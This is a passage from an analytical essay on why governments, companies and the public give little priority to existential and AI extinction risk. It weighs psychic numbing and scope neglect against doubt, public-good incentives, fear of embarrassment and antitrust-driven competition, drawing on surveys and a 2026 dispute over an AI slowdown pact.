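|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1/100 | $0.3 billion | No |
| Russia | 1/50 | $0.6 billion | No |
| United States | 1/20 | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| China | 1/5 | $6 billion | Yes |

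The United States and China would each do better still if the other paid, so it's possible that nobody would. Governments also have an incentive to create risks, since most of the damage would fall on foreigners. Ord adds that even a world government might spend too little, because most of the people who would benefit haven't been born. Bostrom also calls reducing existential risk a global public good, and he points out that a ban on a dangerous technology may achieve little if even a few countries refuse to join.

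But this arithmetic explains less than it seems to. Britain's 1% of the victims would be about 70 million people. At $7 million each, their lives are worth $490 trillion, so lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth $490 million to Britain. Yet in 2020, according to Ord, the body responsible for the continued ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Posner valued a life at only $50,000, to show that precautions were worthwhile even on pessimistic assumptions. At that value, the one-in-a-million reduction would still be worth $3.5 million to Britain, more than twice the body's budget.

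A selfish government that believed in the danger and thought it could reduce the risk even slightly would therefore spend much more than governments were spending. The public-good problem explains why countries spend less than they should, but not why they spend almost nothing. Disbelief could explain that, and so could scope neglect, since officials who feel no difference between 70,000 deaths and 70 million would not make this calculation.

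Ord also blames politics. Elections and news cycles keep politicians' attention on the short term, and because the benefits of safety are spread over everyone, no group of voters campaigns for them. When he raised existential risk with senior politicians and civil servants, they were often deeply concerned but felt that dealing with it was above their pay grade. Their reaction is closer to the diffusion of responsibility in the bystander experiments than to numbing.

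Researchers have weak incentives too. In Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* (2020), Ord said it was harder to publish journal articles on these risks than on questions that thousands of people had already written about. His own funding let him work for years on a less fashionable subject.

In an often-repeated comparison, Ord's chapter says the world was spending tens of millions of dollars on reducing existential risk from AI and billions on making AI more capable, a ratio of very roughly one to a hundred. These figures are from 2020, before the release of ChatGPT and the investment boom that followed, so they don't reflect current spending. A lopsided ratio also doesn't show why people neglect safety. Companies can sell a more capable system, while much of the benefit of preventing extinction goes to people who will never pay them.

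### Precautions that backfire

In 2005, Wiener argued against governments adopting every precaution they can think of. The less likely the catastrophes we are willing to consider, the more of them we can imagine, and we can't act on them all. Precautions can also cause catastrophes. An attempt to deflect an asteroid, for example, might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. He thought it would be "ironic and mistaken" to ignore unlikely disasters caused by precautions while trying to prevent other unlikely disasters.

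His remedy is to look for measures that reduce several risks at once, which he calls *risk-superior moves*. The example in the 2020 essay is the car airbag, which saved adults but killed some children. Moving children to the back seat and designing airbags that adjust to the passenger reduced both dangers.

Wiener doesn't apply this to AI, but Bostrom's 2002 paper contains an example. He listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might go extinct, but also argued that getting superintelligence early was desirable because it could help protect us from other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. On that view, delaying AI reduces one extinction risk but increases another. People who oppose a pause in AI development for this reason may be wrong, but they aren't neglecting the number of lives at stake, because their disagreement is about which policy puts those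 lives in more danger.

### A million people in Central Park

Ord's fourth source of neglect, after economics, politics and psychology, is novelty. Our moral traditions developed over thousands of years, but humanity has only been able to destroy itself since the middle of the twentieth century. Ord finds this encouraging, because traditions can catch up. Environmentalism became a force in world politics only about twenty years before he was born, and it was already a large part of his moral education as a child.

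Ord also argues that existential risk can rouse "major global concern, from the elite to the grass roots", as nuclear weapons did. Bertrand Russell began his first essay on what the atomic bomb meant for humanity three days after the bombing of Hiroshima. In 1982 a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to protest against nuclear weapons, the largest protest in American history up to then. People also marched in Australia, which had no nuclear weapons.

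If numbing made people unable to care about deaths on this scale, these protests could not have happened. Wiener's theory fits them a little better. Nobody had experienced a full-scale nuclear war, but people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, so they had something to imagine. People may also have marched for reasons other than the size of the death toll. Ord's parents took him on the marches when he was a small child because they wanted to protect him, as Slovic would expect, since a single child moves people more than a multitude does.

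The protests faded when the Cold War ended. The United States and Russia still had huge stockpiles of nuclear weapons in 2002, as Bostrom noted, so a war between them could have killed an enormous number of people. But war seemed much less likely, and that was apparently enough for most people to stop worrying.

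## How well numbing explains responses to AI risk

Doubt may also explain indifference to AI risk. On this rival view, people can care about billions of deaths, but most don't expect AI to cause any, and those who do don't see how they could help prevent them. A voter has almost no say in what an AI company builds, and a company that stops may lose its lead to a competitor.

Doubt and helplessness also explain differences between people better than numbing does. Psychologists describe numbing as nearly universal, so it doesn't easily explain why one AI researcher is frightened and a colleague isn't. Colleagues do, however, differ in how likely they think a disaster is. Numbing belongs in the explanation only if it accounts for something that doubt and helplessness don't.

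### Two objections

On Slovic's rising curve, concern never falls as the death toll grows, so the curve can explain why extinction gets too little attention but can't by itself explain why it gets less than smaller disasters do.

This objection can be avoided, because it assumes that the disasters are equally likely. Suppose concern is proportional to the probability of the deaths and to the number of deaths raised to the power *a*. Then a probability *p* of 8 billion deaths causes as much concern as the certain deaths of 8 billion × *p*^(1/*a*) people. For *a*, the table uses the exponent from the corrected water study (0.34) and the steepest slope that Carson and Mitchell fitted (0.63).

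| Chance of extinction | Equivalent certain deaths, proportional response | *a* = 0.63 | *a* = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 207 million | 9 million |
| 5% | 400 million | 69 million | 1.2 million |
| 1% | 80 million | 5 million | 10,000 |

These figures are only illustrations, because people don't discount this neatly and a survey about tap water is a poor guide to how they respond to extinction. But the figures suggest that the effects of doubt and scope neglect multiply. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and responds weakly to scale could, without contradicting themselves, worry more about a problem that kills 20,000 people a year, even if neither the doubt nor the weak response would be enough alone.

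The other objection is that extinction would kill the person thinking about it and their children, and fading compassion for strangers can't explain calm about that. In Slovic's falling curve, compassion is highest for a single victim, and few victims matter more to people than themselves. A partial answer is that nearly every adult now alive will die within a century anyway, so a small extra chance of dying because of AI adds little to a prospect they already live with. This doesn't explain calm in someone who expects AI to kill everyone within a few years.

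Neither objection applies to several of the other proposed mechanisms. People who judge extinction unlikely because they can't recall an example will also think they are unlikely to die in one. The bystander effect occurs even when people are in danger themselves, as the students in the smoke-filled room were. Weak incentives avoid the objections in a different way, because they explain inaction without assuming that anyone is calm. Yudkowsky's separate magisterium also avoids them, because people who hear extinction as a story don't picture themselves in it. This explanation is the closest of these to numbing and has the least evidence.

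### Eighty per cent or everyone

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's comparison to ordinary people. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. (Parfit's figure was 99%, but the researchers wanted recovery to seem plausible.) Most participants ranked them in that order. These people then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and everyone. Those who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction *uniquely* bad.

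Other groups saw altered versions. One group read about zebras as the victims, and another read about a catastrophe that made people sterile instead of killing them. A third group read a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, and a fourth read that this future would be long and free of war, crime and sadness. The table gives the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

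| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People whose top cause is existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the victims and therefore focus on the immediate deaths, which are almost as numerous in a near-extinction as in an extinction. This is nearly the opposite of numbing. If people felt little for the victims, replacing them with zebras should hardly have made extinction stand out more. The sterilisation version is weaker support, because its difference from the plain question fell just short of statistical significance in the US sample.

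However, the experiment doesn't rule out scope neglect. The first difference contains four times as many deaths as the second, so a person whose concern grows in proportion to the number of deaths and a person whose concern levels off early would both choose it. The experiment does show how many people had not considered the future until someone mentioned it. Half of the British group still disagreed after the reminder, perhaps because they don't think we owe anything to people who may never exist.

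The participants also did not seem indifferent. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad, and on average they thought reducing the risk deserved funding somewhat ahead of areas such as education and health care. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) later found that 66 to 70% called extinction bad in two American samples and one Chinese sample. They did not repeat the comparison with 80%.

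### Worry without priority

The American public is uneasy about AI. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties said too fast. About 8 in 10 adults also wanted the government to give high importance to keeping AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

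But about as many wanted it to protect workers, and it isn't clear how many of those worried about control had extinction in mind. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota who mainly feared losing his job. He described self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night and said, "I can just see that happening," whereas few people can picture extinction so easily.

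Extinction ranks low when researchers ask people to compare the dangers of AI. Emslie (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least. AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes a University of Zurich study in which reading about existential threats made people more afraid of those threats, but they still worried much more about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

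Coleman and colleagues found a similar gap for extinction from any cause. In 2022, 63% of their American participants agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". In 2024, a different group of Americans ranked eight issues and put extinction sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. This result fits poorly with numbing in one respect, because the earlier studies of disease treatments found that people respond better to numbers when they compare options side by side. Here comparison seems to have lowered the priority people gave to the issue with the most lives at stake, although the list didn't say how many lives each issue affected.

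Survey estimates are also awkward for the view that people are indifferent because they doubt extinction will happen. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' 2022 survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant in 2023 put it at 15%. Anyone who believed those figures would have little reason to dismiss extinction as too unlikely to matter. But many of the figures are probably guesses made on the spot, and respondents may not have fully believed them. In an older survey that asked *when* humanity would go extinct, only about 3% of people said within 100 years. And when Coleman and colleagues gave some participants a short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences, their median estimate was 5%, against 12% for participants without the course.

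The best reply in defense of the numbing explanation is that, whatever people say, their concern is out of proportion to the stakes. In another experiment, which supports this reply, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely the death of everyone on Earth would have to be before preventing it deserved to be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Half of the participants had first answered the same question about a city of one million people, to help them notice how much bigger humanity is, and their median answer was 9.5%.

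Humanity is about 8,000 times the size of that city. Someone who counts lives equally and would give top priority to saving a city that was certain to die should give the same priority to saving humanity at a risk of 1 in 8,000 (0.0125%). The median answer was 760 times higher, even with the city fresh in mind. A gap this large looks like real scope neglect, though a few people may think that even a doomed city wouldn't deserve top priority, and others may doubt that money would reduce the risk.

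It is less clear that scope neglect determined what people wanted done. The question about the city halved the threshold, but neither it nor the course in multiplication detectably changed how people divided resources between preventing extinction and addressing problems like homelessness. Coleman and colleagues suspect that people's priorities are fairly fixed, and note that many may put present suffering first.

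The polls provide much less evidence about action. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then vote based on food prices. Emslie argues that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. Numbing could explain this, but so could people's belief that they can't do much. Participants in a study by Coleman and colleagues rated the ability of various groups to reduce extinction risk on a scale from 1 to 7, giving governments 5.8 and ordinary citizens 3.0. In the September poll, 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well.

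### Experts and the public

Wiener predicted that experts would worry more than the public about risks nobody has experienced. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for AI in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts who had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. On job losses, 56% of the public and 25% of the experts were highly concerned.

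These figures don't refute Wiener, because general worry about AI isn't worry about extinction. Most people have some experience of losing a job or reading false information, and Wiener expected the public to worry more about dangers like those. The experts were also almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%), which slightly supports him because most Americans had only heard about driverless freight.

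Expert views on extinction risk depend on which experts are surveyed. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3% of AI researchers named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence as their greatest worry, though someone could think this quite possible and still worry more about misuse. Coleman and colleagues cite a different survey, in which 80 experts on extinction risk gave a median estimate of 6% for the chance of human extinction this century from all causes, almost the same as the American public's 5%.

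If both numbers are roughly right, Wiener's prediction fails in the case where it should hold best. The specialists differ from everyone else mainly in how they think people should respond to a 5 or 6% chance of extinction, since many of them would make preventing it the top priority even at far lower odds. Scope neglect could explain that difference, but another possible explanation is that people who choose this work already cared more about the distant future, as the last column of Schubert and colleagues' results suggests.

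### Misjudging the pace

People can underestimate a danger from AI because they underestimate how fast AI is improving. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

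Todd made the same mistake. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 it had scored 94%. He says he was wrong partly because he hadn't appreciated how exponential progress shows up in test scores, where going from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Other forecasts were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast in its survey was close on most tests, including FrontierMath, where forecasters expected 40% and AI scored 40.7%. But there were enough large misses to support the doubt view. Anyone who thought in 2024 that AI was thirty years from a major mathematical discovery had a reason to be calm about superintelligence that was unrelated to the number of people who might die.

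Still, being right about the pace of AI progress doesn't seem to make people act cautiously. According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were the most accurate group, erring only slightly towards optimism, and they went on building it. Public worry also hardly moved as AI improved. Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier. Pew's question only measures which feeling is stronger, so someone who went from uneasy to terrified would give the same answer both times. The small change therefore doesn't establish a failure to respond to scale, though a defender of numbing could read it that way.

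### Looking foolish

Among people with influence, fear of embarrassment may matter more than a lack of feeling. Most unlikely disasters don't happen, so someone who warns of one will probably end up looking like an alarmist who wasted a lot of money. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants on why people hesitate to give such warnings. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a virus would kill millions. A $10 billion vaccine programme could prevent the deaths. Participants' willingness to warn society, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 4.56 if the public would know who they were and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous.

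Another study kept the expected harm about the same in two scenarios. Participants imagined warning of a storm that would kill 100 million people but was only 1% likely, or of one that would kill a million and was 99% likely. They were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income for anonymity when the storm was unlikely. Local politicians showed a similar preference in a version about lost revenue. Caviola and colleagues also asked 500 AI researchers about warning of two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for. The researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of a severe but unlikely risk than a moderate and likely one.

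These situations were imaginary, and most of the effects were modest. Even the named experts in the virus study were, on average, slightly more willing than unwilling to speak. Defenders of the numbing explanation can also reply that embarrassment should matter far less than millions of lives, and that it only seems to compete because people feel so little about deaths on that scale. That may be part of it, but embarrassment is also likely, since the expert who warns about the virus has a 95% chance of being wrong in public.

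Caviola and colleagues found that people were much more willing to warn of a risk if others had already done so. This fits what has happened with AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that by autumn 2026 even the leaders of companies building the most advanced systems were calling for a slowdown. Concern for reputation may explain earlier silence, but it can't explain why the companies didn't slow down after their leaders had called for it.

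### The antitrust dispute

Competition could explain that. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that to coordinate on the pace of AI, companies would need a waiver from antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI down. Their complaint relied on the companies' public statements.

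The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Trump had also resisted a slowdown because he feared that China would pull ahead.

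The executives may be frightened and each waiting for the others to act, as Ord's argument about public goods would predict. A more cynical explanation is that they want to protect their market. Neither explanation requires numbing, and Trump's objection can also be explained without it, because he was weighing one danger against another.

Defenders of the numbing explanation would answer that an executive who truly felt a 10% chance of everyone dying would not let the threat of a lawsuit decide the matter. Some of the legal fear may also be exaggerated. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves companies more room to cooperate on safety than the dispute suggests. But a company that stopped alone might do little to reduce the danger if its rivals carried on, so an executive who fully feels the stakes could behave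 the same way because they doubt that stopping would help.

A waiver would make the two explanations easier to tell apart. If the companies could lawfully slow down together and check that everyone was complying, but still carried on at full speed, competition among them would no longer be much of an excuse, though they could still cite competition from China.
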